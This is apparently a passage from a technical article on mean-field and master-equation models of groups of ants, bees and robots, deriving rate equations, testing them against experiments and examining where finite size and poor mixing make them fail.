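# Mean-field and rate-equation models of groups whose members learn: what they predict and where they fail

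## How a population model is built from the rules of individuals

A population model uses equations to describe how the number of group members in each of a few states changes over time, without tracking individuals. Epidemiologists use such models to count susceptible and infected people, chemists use them to count molecules, and biologists use them to count the ants at each of several food sources. Roboticists have adopted the method for groups of simple robots. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, turns it into a procedure for deriving equations for the whole group from the control program of one robot.

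An agent is one member of the group, such as an insect, a robot, a learning program or a running instance of a language model. A fixed-rule agent's chance of taking each next action depends on its present state and surroundings in a way that never changes. An adaptive agent's rule for choosing actions changes with experience. Population models were developed for fixed-rule agents. How much of the method still works for adaptive agents depends on which steps of the derivation use the fixed rule, so this section goes through the derivation line by line.

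### States, head counts and transition rates

The modeller first chooses a list of states, each a label for a set of related behaviours. The states must not overlap, so that each agent is in exactly one at any moment. For robots that collect pucks and carry them to a home base, Lerman and colleagues use the states searching, homing and avoiding collisions. Detecting a puck and gripping it count as part of searching, because they take too little time to need states of their own.

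Modellers must judge which individuals to lump together in one state, and lumping can make a model less accurate. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, modelled small robots that had to agree on one of two floor colours. Equations that tracked only the robots' opinions matched the simulated swarm qualitatively. They matched it closely in numbers once they also distinguished robots that were out measuring a colour from those that were broadcasting their opinion.

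Once the states are defined, the model tracks only how many agents are in each state, not which ones. Banisch and Lima (2012) stress in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* that N agents can be assigned to two states in 2^N ways. There are only N + 1 possible head counts, so 50 agents have about 10^15 possible assignments but only 51 possible counts.

The number of agents in each state changes according to transition rates. A transition rate is the probability per unit time that an agent passes from one state to another. A rate of 0.02 per second means a chance of about 0.002 in the next tenth of a second. Modellers can sometimes calculate the rate from geometry. Lerman and colleagues consider a robot that travels at 8 cm per second and detects objects across a strip 14 cm wide. It sweeps 112 square centimetres each second in a round arena of about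 5,000 square centimetres, so it encounters any particular object at a rate of about 0.02 per second. When modellers can't calculate a rate this way, they fit it to data. Lerman and colleagues consider finding the right form for the rates the main difficulty in applying the method to real systems.

### An example with two options

Ants with two identical food sources tend to crowd onto one for a while and then switch to the other. The economist Alan Kirman explained this by recruitment, in which an ant from one source meets an ant from the other and converts it. Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, write this encounter like a chemical reaction that turns one ant from each source into two from the same source. Kirman's ants also sometimes change source on their own, and Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020),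 in *Schrödinger's ants*, give the full model with both processes.

A simpler version will do for most purposes. It drops the spontaneous changes and lets one option recruit better than the other. Of N agents, n are committed to option A and the remaining N − n to option B. Agents meet at random. An agent at B therefore finds itself facing an A-agent a fraction n/N of the time, and it converts at rate a × n/N. Since N − n agents are exposed to this, the count n goes up by one at the rate

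U(n) = a (N − n) n/N

and, by the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, goes down by one at the rate

D(n) = b n (N − n)/N.

(The denominator should strictly be N − 1, because an agent cannot meet itself, but the difference is negligible in a large group.) The constants a and b measure how well each side recruits. In the robots of Zakir and colleagues, they differ because each robot advertises its option for a time proportional to the quality it has measured, so a robot that copies a random neighbour is more likely to hear about the better option.

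### The master equation

Random meetings make n unpredictable in any single run, so the exact description is a probability. Let P(n, t) be the probability that exactly n agents are at A at time t. To find it a moment Δt later, sum over every count m that the group might have now:

P(n, t + Δt) = Σ P(n, t + Δt | m, t) P(m, t).

This sum over cases holds for any process. The substantive assumption is that the conditional probability in the sum depends only on the present count m and the rates, not on how the group reached m. A process with this property is called Markov, or memoryless.

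If Δt is short enough, at most one agent switches. The group can then reach n from n − 1 by an upward step or from n + 1 by a downward step, or it can already be at n and stay there. Writing out those three terms, subtracting P(n, t), dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives

dP(n)/dt = U(n − 1) P(n − 1) + D(n + 1) P(n + 1) − [U(n) + D(n)] P(n).

This is the master equation, in which the probability of a head count rises as probability flows in from neighbouring counts and falls as it flows out. The form is the same with more than two states, except that n becomes a list of head counts and probability flows in from every list that one switch can turn into n. Taking the limit of short Δt requires agents that act at their own times. If they all updated together on a common clock, several could switch in one tick, however short the tick, and a difference equation from tick to tick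 should be used instead.

The master equation is exact given its rates, but it is usually too large to solve. For a hundred agents, it consists of 101 coupled equations if each agent has two possible states, and about 4.6 million if each has five.

### From the master equation to the rate equation

Most users want the average, ⟨n⟩ = Σ n P(n), where the angle brackets stand for an average over many repeated runs. Multiply the master equation by n and sum over all n. Each upward step adds one to the count and each downward step removes one, so nearly everything cancels and what remains is

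d⟨n⟩/dt = ⟨U(n) − D(n)⟩ = s ⟨n (N − n)/N⟩, with s = a − b.

No approximation has entered yet, and the equation is useless as it stands. Its right-hand side contains the average of n², which nobody knows. One can derive an equation for ⟨n²⟩ in the same way, but that one contains ⟨n³⟩, and the sequence never ends. Cutting it off takes a closure, an approximation that expresses the unknown quantities through the known ones. The crudest closure, and by far the most common, is the mean-field approximation. Write F(n) for U(n) − D(n), and replace the average of the function by the function of the average:

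⟨F(n)⟩ ≈ F(⟨n⟩).

In the example this amounts to putting ⟨n⟩² in the place of ⟨n²⟩. With x = ⟨n⟩/N for the average fraction at A, the result is

dx/dt = s x (1 − x).

This is a rate equation, a differential equation for the average number or fraction of agents in each state.

In this example, the replacement discards V, the variance of the fraction n/N from one run to another. Without the approximation, the equation would be dx/dt = s [x (1 − x) − V]. The approximation is therefore good when V is small compared with x (1 − x), that is, when different runs of the same experiment give similar results. Lerman and colleagues state the condition as a probability distribution with a single sharp peak, and *Cavity-induced bifurcation in classical rate theory* (2022) arrives at a similar one for molecules that hop between two wells. In surface chemistry, *Towards an efficient multiscale modeling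 of low-dimensional reactive systems* (2012) describes mean-field equations as neglecting every correlation between pairs or larger groups of sites. In a model of agents, this means each agent responds to the population average, whatever the agents near it are doing. If the agents did not influence one another, F(n) would be a straight line in n, and the replacement would introduce no error.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, checked this step by simulation. Their individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the other player does. In each round of updating, one random individual compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Defectors have the same advantage at every mixture, so the fraction x of defectors follows the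 equation above with a constant s. The simulations started with 10% defectors. The gap between the average simulated fraction and the equation's solution shrank with population size in proportion to 1/N, as V does.

Their second result matters more for adaptive agents. When individuals reproduced in proportion to payoff instead of copying in pairs, defectors still won, but the derivation gave a different equation, in which they took over faster. The takeover curve therefore depends on the individual rule and can't be derived just from knowing which option will win.

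### Solving the example

The ratio x/(1 − x), the odds that a randomly picked agent is at A, grows by the factor e^(st) in time t. Solving for x gives the S-shaped logistic curve

x(t) = x₀ / [x₀ + (1 − x₀) e^(−st)],

where x₀ is the fraction at the start. Take s = 0.1 per minute. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and at 90% they are 9 to 1, so they must grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/0.1, about 44 minutes. The half-way point comes after 22. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them on a colony or a swarm.

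The solution depends only on the difference between a and b. Recruitment rates of 0.3 and 0.2 per minute give the same 44 minutes as rates of 0.1 and 0, although the first pair produces five times as many conversions at any given mixture, most of which cancel out. The master equation includes these extra conversions, which increase the scatter between runs. In small groups, this scatter can matter considerably even when every rule is fixed.

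### How this differs from simulating every agent

An agent-by-agent simulation keeps a separate record for each agent, which can include its position, memory and acquaintances, and updates the records one event at a time. Lerman and colleagues review experiments in which two robots must cooperate to pull a stick out of the ground. The experimenters used physical robots, a detailed simulator that computed every robot's path and sensor readings, and a simpler simulation that treated each robot's encounters as random events with probabilities taken from geometry. The simpler simulation ran 300 times faster than the detailed one, but it still had to process the robots one by one, whereas rate equations take as long to solve for 5,000 robots as for five.

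The master equation lies in between. Zakir and colleagues used the Gillespie algorithm, which randomly draws the time and type of the next switch, to generate individual noisy histories of the head counts without tracking each robot.

Besides taking less computation than a simulation, the formula ln(81)/s covers all positive values of s at once and shows that doubling s halves the time. A simulation gives an answer only for the parameter values that someone chose to run. But the model behind the formula leaves out anything about the agents that is not in the list of states.

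### What the derivation took for granted

The derivation of dx/dt = s x (1 − x) from individual encounters used five assumptions, each introduced at a specific line.

- Many agents. The line ⟨F(n)⟩ ≈ F(⟨n⟩) needs V to be small. Galstyan, Hogg and Lerman, in *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots*, appeal to the law of large numbers: if very many agents run the same program independently, separate instances of the swarm behave almost identically. Size is no complete guarantee, and *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) finds the link between large finite populations and their infinite-population equation weaker than one might expect.

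- Good mixing. The factor n/N in U(n) is the chance that a B-agent's next encounter is with an A-agent, and it equals the overall fraction at A only in a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If A-agents cluster in one corner, most B-agents rarely meet one. Galstyan and colleagues regard plain head counts as too coarse for such cases, ants that follow chemical trails among them, and use a density of agents at each location instead.

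- Memoryless rates. This enters where the conditional probability P(n, t + Δt | m, t) takes its value from m alone. A robot that lets go of a stick after a fixed waiting time already breaks the assumption, because its chance of letting go depends on how long it has held on. Lerman and colleagues restored it by giving the robot a constant chance of release per second. In principle memory can also go into the definition of the state, at the price of many more states.

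- Interchangeable agents. Writing P(n), in place of a probability for each of the 2^N assignments, presupposes that agents are exchangeable: swapping their labels changes the probability of nothing. Banisch and Lima give a small counterexample. Three agents copy one another at random, but agents 2 and 3 never meet. Suppose two of the three are at A. If the odd one out is agent 1, it can copy either of the others, and the chance that all three are at A after the next step is twice what it is if the odd one out is agent 2 or 3. The count is two in every case, so the count alone no longer determines what happens next. Uniform mixing does not secure this assumption either, since a thoroughly mixed population may still contain a few agents that persuade twice as well as the rest.

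- Rules that do not change. In U(n) and D(n) the letters a and b are constants, and solving the rate equation treated s as the same number from the first minute to the last.

The assumptions are not independent. In *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012), the agents have no memory, but as soon as mixing stops being uniform, the next head count depends on a long history of earlier counts, because those counts carry information about who is where.

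Individuals can follow a constant rule while their surroundings change. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) adapts Kirman's model to a food source that runs down as the colony feeds on it, with ants that become more likely to leave the longer they stay. The modeller adds the food level as a variable, and the ants' response to any given level stays the same, whereas learning changes the response itself. Because s is the difference between a and b, a modest change in response can be enough to stop a takeover. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 per minute, a takeover is due in 44 minutes, but if B-agents learn to ignore one in three A-recruiters, s falls to zero and the takeover stops.

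## What the models predict correctly for ants, bees and robots with fixed rules

During a single decision, an ant on a trail or a scout bee in a swarm responds to the same surroundings in much the same way throughout, and a simple robot runs a fixed program. Population models describe such agents well. They explain why a colony settles on one of two identical paths, how a swarm avoids splitting between two equally good nest sites, and when adding robots stops being useful. The evidence varies in strength, because some equations were compared with the same data used to set their constants, while others matched the robots' behavior using constants taken from the robots' program.

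### Ants on a bridge with two branches

Argentine ants lay pheromone, a chemical that other ants follow, as they walk. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, gave a colony a bridge with two equal branches. At first the ants used both branches in similar numbers, and later they settled on one. The model gives the probability that the next ant goes left as

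P_L = (h + L)^c / [(h + L)^c + (h + R)^c],

where L and R are the amounts of pheromone on the left and right branches, in units of what one passing ant leaves behind. The constant h sets how much pheromone it takes before the choice differs noticeably from a coin toss. The exponent c sets how strongly a given difference tips the choice. The values usually quoted for this experiment are about c = 2 and h = 20.

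With those values, after one ant has gone left, the next goes left with probability 21²/(21² + 20²), or 52%. After 100 crossings, 60 of them on the left, the probability is 80²/(80² + 60²), or 64%. This is higher than the 60% of earlier crossings that went left, so the lead widens.

A rate equation shows when this happens. Let T be the total number of crossings so far and D the difference L − R. Near an even split, the choice function gives

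dD/dT = c D/(2h + T),

so D grows in proportion to (2h + T)^c. The relative lead, D/(2h + T), grows in proportion to (2h + T)^(c − 1). With c = 2 and h = 20, it doubles by the 40th crossing and doubles again by the 120th. With c = 1 it would not grow at all, and the traffic would settle at whatever split the first few dozen ants happened to produce. One branch therefore wins only if c is greater than 1. The equation can't predict which branch it will be, because from an exactly even start it stays even, and only the random choices of the early ants create a lead.

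This success is limited because the constants in the choice function change from one experiment to another, although its form does not. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) point out in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* that when researchers fitted the function to the behaviour of whole colonies, the best exponent changed with the set-up. An experiment with ants in a corridor gave c = 4.

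Perna and colleagues filmed ants exploring an empty arena and analysed about 600,000 tracked movements. They estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had already passed over it. An ant's average turn was proportional to (L − R)/(L + R), where L and R are the amounts of pheromone on its left and right. This is Weber's law, and it corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the choice function, at which no branch should win. A branch can still win because ants' headings also scatter at random, by about as much as the largest average turn. An ant goes left when its average turn plus the scatter is to the left, and the probability of this is an S-shaped function of the pheromone difference, much like the original choice function. Simulated ants that followed the measured rule formed trails and reproduced the published bridge results. The colony-level equation had therefore predicted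 the outcome correctly, even though it does not describe how a single ant behaves.

### Honeybees choosing between equal nest sites

A honeybee swarm that has left its hive sends out several hundred scouts to look for a new nest cavity. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to the site. The swarm moves once enough scouts support the same site. If two sites are equally good, support could split evenly and stay that way.

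Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, put two swarms, one at a time, on an island with no natural nest cavities and offered each two identical boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, then recorded which bees gave stop signals, short vibrations that a bee usually delivers by butting her head against a dancer. A dancer rarely reacts to one signal, but several make her more likely to quit. While the swarms were still deciding, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. In two other swarms that had found only one box, 26% of dancers received any stop signal, compared with 66% in the swarms with two. Scouts from each box mainly inhibited dancers for the other box, a pattern that biologists call cross-inhibition.

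The team derived rate equations from the behaviour of individual bees and compared three versions. In the first, scouts converted each other directly. In the second, they sent stop signals to any dancer they met, and in the third, they sent them mostly to dancers for the rival site. National Geographic's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that scouts choosing between two equal sites reached a consensus only when the two factions could selectively silence each other.

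Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed the version with targeted signals in detail. Let x and y be the fractions of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let u = 1 − x − y be the uncommitted fraction. Then

dx/dt = γ_A u + ρ_A x u − α_A x − σ x y

dy/dt = γ_B u + ρ_B y u − α_B y − σ x y.

In the first equation, uncommitted scouts discover site A at rate γ_A, and dancers recruit them to it at rate ρ_A. Committed scouts abandon the site spontaneously at rate α_A, and σ is the strength of the stop signals that supporters of B send to supporters of A. In the standard version, the discovery and recruitment rates equal the site's value v, and the abandonment rate equals 1/v, so scouts find and advertise a better site faster and abandon it more slowly.

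If both sites have the same value, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x − y)/dt = (x − y)(v u − 1/v).

The stop-signal term has cancelled because the signals remove scouts from both factions at the same rate, so they don't directly favour the larger faction. They break the deadlock by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, from which the larger faction recruits more. Its lead grows once the pool exceeds 1/v² of all scouts, which is 4% for v = 5. Without stop signals, an even split leaves only 1.3% uncommitted, so the deadlock holds.

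Putting u = 1/v² into the condition for an even split to persist gives the critical strength of the stop signal:

σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)².

For v = 5, this strength is 500/576, or about 0.87. Below it, the swarm returns to an even split after any small disturbance. Above it, the even split is unstable and chance determines which site wins. At σ = 2, for example, the equations settle with 84% of scouts committed to one site, 12% to the other and 4% uncommitted.

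The threshold falls as the sites get better. It is 1.69 for two sites of value 3, so a swarm with σ = 1 would stay undecided between them but would choose between two sites of value 5. Pais and colleagues see this as an advantage. In their simulation, a swarm with two equally poor sites stayed deadlocked until scouts found a better one, which it then chose. If scouts found nothing better, the swarm could still break the deadlock by gradually strengthening its stop signals. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) describes the threshold as inversely proportional to the average value of the sites, which agrees with the formula for large v, where it approaches 4/v.

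*Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016) reports two signalling thresholds for three equal sites. Above the lower threshold, the swarm can settle on any one of the sites, but an even three-way split remains stable until signalling passes the upper threshold. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on how the scouts were distributed at the start.

Observations of bees support the mechanism more firmly than they support these numbers. Pais and colleagues report qualitative agreement with real swarms, which can pick one good site over four mediocre ones. The value of σ may also differ between colonies, since *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* finds that bees in colonies of different sizes respond differently to stop signals. The equations cover only the period before the decision. After Seeley and colleagues' swarms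 had chosen a site and were preparing to fly, dancers received 185 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own, about what would be expected if scouts signalled indiscriminately.

### Robots that collect pucks

Robots allow a stricter test than insects do, because the modeller can read their rules from the program. In the foraging model of Lerman and colleagues, home is at the edge of the arena, and a robot that comes too close to another stops, turns and moves away. Of the N robots, S are searching, H are homing, and A_s and A_h are avoiding a collision while searching and while homing. With M pucks still undelivered, the equations are

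dS/dt = −α_p S (M − H − A_h) − α_r S (S + N) + H/τ_h + A_s/τ

dH/dt = α_p S (M − H − A_h) − α_r′ H (H + N) + A_h/τ − H/τ_h

dA_h/dt = α_r′ H (H + N) − A_h/τ

dM/dt = −H/τ_h,

and A_s is whatever remains of the N robots.

The first term in the first equation describes searchers that find a puck, and its bracket leaves out the pucks that other robots are already carrying. The second term describes searchers that meet another robot. S appears again inside its bracket because when two searchers meet, both stop searching. The last two terms describe robots that resume searching after delivering a puck or getting clear of another robot.

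Lerman and colleagues set the rate of finding a given puck at 0.015 per second and the rate of meeting another robot at 0.04 per second. They doubled the meeting rate to 0.08 for homing robots, because robots crowd near home. Avoiding a collision took 3 seconds. An undisturbed trip home took 16 seconds. With interference, the estimated time in a group of N robots is 16 × (1 + 0.08 × 3 × N) seconds, or about 35 seconds in a group of five.

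The modellers compared the predictions with a simulator that ran one to ten robots in an arena with 20 pucks. Extra robots shortened the job at first, but beyond a certain group size they lengthened it, and each additional robot lowered the output per robot. The model agreed well with the simulations after one correction. The modellers had treated the avoiding time τ as a property of a single robot, but let it increase with the group size N because robots in larger groups often had to make several manoeuvres to get clear of each other.

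Lerman and colleagues also describe a study by Sugawara's group in which home was at the centre of the arena, where it caused less crowding. The group's model for robots that did not communicate left out avoidance and predicted that the time needed would fall in proportion to 1/N, with no optimal group size. Both simulations and physical robots confirmed this. The two results are compatible, but the modeller has to know where the robots get in each other's way before choosing the model's states.

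Stick-pulling experiments, in which a robot that has gripped a stick waits for a second robot, also allow a comparison with physical robots. In the rate equation, the number of successful pulls is proportional to the fraction of robots searching times the fraction gripping, so it is highest when half of them are gripping. With Lerman and colleagues' constants, the best average waiting time before letting go is roughly 20 seconds for two robots among four sticks and roughly 40 seconds for four robots. Above about 1.5 robots per stick, waiting longer never reduces the number of pulls. Experiments with two to six robots also showed a best waiting time when robots were scarce and none when they were plentiful, but the experimenters placed the boundary at about one robot per stick.

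Mean-field methods assume many agents, but their predictions have also matched more detailed models of small groups. Lerman and colleagues cite work by Pacala and others on how ants divide up tasks, in which the rate equation agreed quantitatively with the exact random model for as few as ten ants. This work compared two models, so it supports the mean-field approximation but doesn't test the rules assumed for the ants. Lerman and colleagues also cite Martinoli and Easton, whose equations agreed quantitatively with simulations of 16 to 24 robots.

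### Robots that decide with biased information

Zakir and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in swarm experiments that compared two decision rules under many conditions. Under direct switching, a robot copies a random neighbour's opinion. Under cross-inhibition, which the designers borrowed from honeybees, a committed robot that hears the rival opinion becomes uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots adopt a neighbour's opinion.

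In a fraction η of its updates, a robot uses information that doesn't reflect what its peers think. This can come from a stubborn robot that never changes its mind, from a message that an attacker has altered, or from the colour of the floor under the robot. A fraction η_A of these updates favour option A, and η_B favour option B. With option qualities q_A and q_B, the basic equation for direct switching is

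dx/dt = (1 − η)(q_A − q_B) x y + η(η_A y − η_B x).

If η is zero, this is the logistic equation for two competing options, and the better option takes over completely. But with qualities of 1 and 0.92 and outside information that favours neither option, the better option ends up with 77% of the robots at η = 0.05 and 58% at η = 0.2. If the qualities are equal, the first term vanishes, and any amount of unbiased outside information pulls the swarm to an even split.

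The basic equation for cross-inhibition is

dx/dt = (1 − η) x (q_A u − q_B y) + η(η_A u − η_B x),

with a matching equation for y. Suppose that both qualities equal 1 and the outside information is unbiased. Subtracting the two equations, as for the bees, gives

d(x − y)/dt = (x − y)[(1 − η) u − η/2].

At an even split, each option has a third of the robots and the remaining third are uncommitted. A small lead therefore grows when (1 − η)/3 is greater than η/2, that is, when η is below 0.4. Zakir and colleagues report about the same limit. The limit drops to about 0.17 if outside information makes a robot switch directly to the other option instead of becoming uncommitted.

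They tested the equations against simulations of 100 Kilobots, small robots that move at 1 cm per second, and ran 24 trials with 50 physical ones. The basic equations correctly predicted the kind of outcome, which was a single stable mixture under direct switching and a clear majority for one option, sometimes the worse one, under cross-inhibition. To predict the fraction of robots favouring each option accurately, the equations also had to include the measuring and broadcasting phases.

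A committed robot spends about 100 seconds on average measuring the floor. It then broadcasts its opinion for an average of 40 seconds times the quality it measured. An uncommitted robot stays silent for about 30 seconds. Adding these phases gives the cross-inhibition model five states instead of three. It also changes the chance that a robot hears about A. In the basic model, this chance depends on the fraction of all robots that support A, but real robots can hear only those that are broadcasting.

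The modellers took the average durations from the robots' program instead of fitting them, so the close match with the simulations is stronger evidence than the fit to the ant bridges. The physical robots followed the predicted trends, with small deviations near full consensus that the team attributes to robots getting stuck at the walls. Crowding and patchy contact can cause larger errors in other Kilobot experiments.

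Rate equations alone can't give the probability that a swarm using cross-inhibition picks the worse option. When both options start with equal support, the equations predict that the swarm picks the better one, but in a small swarm a run of chance encounters can give the worse option a decisive lead. Zakir and colleagues calculated these probabilities from random simulations of the master equation and found that larger swarms picked the worse option less often.

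### Why these agents suit the equations

All these agents have few relevant states, and an observer can usually tell which one an agent is in. A scout bee is dancing for one site, dancing for another, or not dancing. Even the more detailed Kilobot model has only five states.

Their memory is also short. A Kilobot stores one opinion and discards its floor measurements at the end of each round. Perna and colleagues found that ants respond to the pheromone within about a centimetre ahead of them and do not add it up over time. The trail holds the colony's history, and the model already includes it as L and R. Aron and Pasteels (1989), in *Spatial Organisation in the Argentine Ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr*, analysed the lengths of the marks ants leave and concluded that trail-laying is not strictly memoryless, although a memoryless model is a good approximation.

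None of the models requires an agent to recognise another individual. A scout that sends targeted stop signals has to detect which site a dancer is advertising, perhaps from the dance itself or from an odour, but it doesn't need to know which bee is dancing. The model therefore needs to include only the number of dancers for each site.

Finally, the rules stay the same over the period the model covers. A programmer fixes a robot's rules. Pais and colleagues treat the bees' signalling rates as quantities that evolution could tune over generations, but a swarm chooses its home within a few days. Perna and colleagues cite a control experiment in which about the same proportion of ants laid pheromone on the way to food after 20 minutes as after 10. Some ants learn from experience, but a constant response was enough to explain why the ants came to favour one branch of the bridge.

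## Errors that appear even when no agent learns

Rate equations can mispredict groups whose members never change their rules. The group may be too small for an average to describe it, or its members may meet only some of the others. These causes may also account for part of the error in a model of learning agents, and a researcher who ignores them will attribute too much of that error to learning. Simulating fixed-rule agents in a group of the same size and layout gives the baseline error.

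### What large numbers guarantee

The standard guarantee for rate equations is a theorem that Thomas Kurtz published in the early 1970s. It covers groups in which an agent's transition rates depend smoothly on the fractions of agents in each state, and not separately on the group size N. For any fixed time span T and tolerance δ, the probability that the group's fractions stay within δ of the rate equation's solution until time T approaches 1 as N grows. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) summarises the result, with remaining scatter of order 1/√N. That is about ten percentage points for 100 agents and one for 10,000.

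*Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) explains why this works. In a short interval, members of a large group make many switches, but the fraction in each state barely changes. The switches therefore happen at nearly constant rates, and their randomness averages out.

The average over many runs is closer to the equation's prediction than a single run is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations described earlier, the error in the average shrank in proportion to 1/N. But someone with one swarm gets only one run, so the relevant error is the 1/√N scatter.

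The theorem applies to a time span T that is fixed before N grows, so *Convergence to equilibrium for density dependent Markov jump processes* (2025) recommends it for fixed, finite intervals. *Delay-induced periodic behavior in competitive populations* (2020) gives an explicit bound for groups with two states. The chance that a group strays from its equation by more than δ shrinks exponentially with N, but the bound multiplies δ by e^(−LT), where L measures how steeply the rates change with the fractions. In the recruitment example, L is the larger of the two recruitment rates. If L is 0.3 per minute, extending the time span by ten minutes takes at least 400 times as many agents to keep the same bound. This is a worst case, and many groups follow their equations for much longer, but others eventually do something the equation doesn't predict at all.

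### A group that moves when its equation stands still

If both options in the recruitment example recruit equally well, then a = b and s = 0. The rate equation becomes dx/dt = 0, so a group that starts evenly split should stay evenly split.

The predicted constant share of A-agents is exactly right as an average over runs, but no individual run stays at that share. Each switch adds or removes one A-agent with equal probability, so the count wanders until it reaches 0 or N, where it stops because no agent is left to recruit for the other option. The constant average determines how often each option wins. If A starts with 30% of the agents, its average share must still be 30% once every run has ended at 0 or 100%, so A must win 30% of the runs.

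The master equation also gives the pace. From a starting fraction x₀, the variance between runs grows as

V = x₀(1 − x₀)(1 − e^(−2at/N)).

With a = 0.1 per minute and an even start, a typical run of 100 agents has strayed from the even split by about 15 percentage points after 44 minutes, and a typical run of 10,000 agents by about 1.5. This is the 1/√N scatter in Kurtz's theorem. A larger group delays the failure but doesn't prevent it, because the group still reaches consensus after an average of about N ln 2/a, which is 11.5 hours for 100 agents and 48 days for 10,000.

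### Ants that flip between two food sources

Consensus is no longer permanent once ants can also change source on their own, as they do in the full version of the ant model from Kirman's *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993). Kirman pointed out that people choosing between restaurants show the same swings from one option to the other. If each ant changes source spontaneously at rate ε, and recruitment is equally strong on both sides, the rate equation is

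dx/dt = ε(1 − 2x).

It pulls any split back towards one half. In simulations by Biancalani and colleagues, small colonies did the opposite. Most of the ants fed at one source for a long time, then most of them moved to the other. The critical colony size is

N_c = a/ε.

When all the ants are at one source, an ant strays once every 1/(εN) on average. Within a time of order 1/a, it either rejoins the majority or recruits a companion. If N is well below a/ε, one of these usually happens before another ant strays, and the colony spends most of its time at or near consensus. In a much larger colony, ants stray faster than recruitment can bring them back together. *Exact results for a noise-induced bistable system* (2015) solves the master equation without the large-N approximation that Biancalani and colleagues used, and likewise attributes the two favoured states entirely to noise.

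With a = 1 and ε = 0.001, the critical size is 1,000 ants. In the simulations, colonies of 500 spent most of their time near one extreme or the other. At 1,000 every split was about equally common, and at 1,500 an even split was the most common.

The rate equation is still a poor guide at 1,500. The formula that Biancalani and colleagues derived for the long-run distribution implies that a source's share of the ants has a standard deviation of

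1/[2√(1 + 2N/N_c)],

which is 25 percentage points in a colony of 1,500. Bringing it down to 5 points would take about 50,000 ants.

Measuring the time between flips could test the explanation. In small colonies this time averages roughly 1/ε + 2N/a, so it hardly depends on colony size when N is far below N_c. This is because a colony of N ants produces N times as many strays as a single ant would, but each stray has only a 1/N chance of eventually converting the whole colony. Biancalani and colleagues proposed estimating ε and N_c by timing flips in colonies of different sizes, but they did not try this on ants.

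Such an experiment would be worth doing because the bridge model from the previous section explains concentration differently. In that model, an exponent above 1 in the ants' response to pheromone lets them concentrate on one branch in a colony of any size. Concentration should disappear in large enough colonies if noise is the cause, but if the pheromone response is the cause, concentration should persist and only the flips should become rarer.

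The timing of a colony's switches can also suggest learning where there is none. In the model in *Noise-induced manifolds*, where the food supply declines, a colony that has just switched is unlikely to switch again soon. An observer might wrongly conclude that the ants remember the last switch.

### Robots out of range and robots in the way

The results so far assume good mixing. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, examined how much mixing a swarm needs. They put up to 35 Kilobots in a round arena with a radius of 20 cm and had them choose between sites of quality 7 and 10. Robots advertising a site wandered, while uncommitted robots stood still and received messages. An uncommitted robot's chance of choosing a site depended on a fixed chance of discovering it and on how many robots within range were advertising it.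 Messages reached 7 cm, so even at the highest density a robot had only about four others in range at any moment.

With 35 robots, support for each site still came close to the mean-field prediction because the robots' movement made up for their short range. The team treated two robots as linked if they came within range of each other during one decision step of about 8 seconds, then looked for the range that would join most of the swarm into one network. Stationary robots needed a range of about 6.5 cm, while moving robots needed about 3.75 cm, just over a robot's 3.3 cm diameter.

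Support for the better site also depended on robot density. It rose as the team added robots to the same arena, then levelled off near the mean-field value at about 30 robots. Very small groups did not reach strong consensus, which the team defined as twice as much support for the better site as for the worse one.

The size of the error depended on how much the robots copied each other. Robots that relied only on their own discoveries behaved the same at any range. When robots relied heavily on their neighbours, results varied widely between the physical runs, of which the team had only five for each setting. In simulations of stationary robots, small isolated clusters could keep favouring one site for long periods without hearing about the other, which increased support for the worse site.

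Adding robots helps only until they get in each other's way. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (Soma, Vardharajan and colleagues, 2023) simulated up to 150 wheeled robots in an arena 4 metres square. The robots had an easy choice between sites of quality 0.9 and 0.1. With a honeybee-style method, in which robots visited a site and returned to a central nest area to advertise it, the best group size was roughly 20 to 60. With 150 robots and a communication range of 0.4 or 0.8 metres, no run reached agreement within the limit of 6,000 seconds. Recruitment had sent so many robots towards the better site that they formed a barrier at its edge, and robots carrying news could not get through.

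A second method let the robots pass along a shared record of each site's quality, so information could get through a traffic jam even when robots could not. In every run with this method, the robots settled on the better site in time. The jams had mainly stopped information from spreading, and the robots could still tell a good site from a bad one.

Kurtz's theorem applies when the group size N grows while the rates stay the same functions of the fractions of members in each state. Adding robots to an arena of fixed size changes those functions, so the swarm's behavior can deviate further from the equation's predictions as the swarm grows.

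### Neighbours who share neighbours

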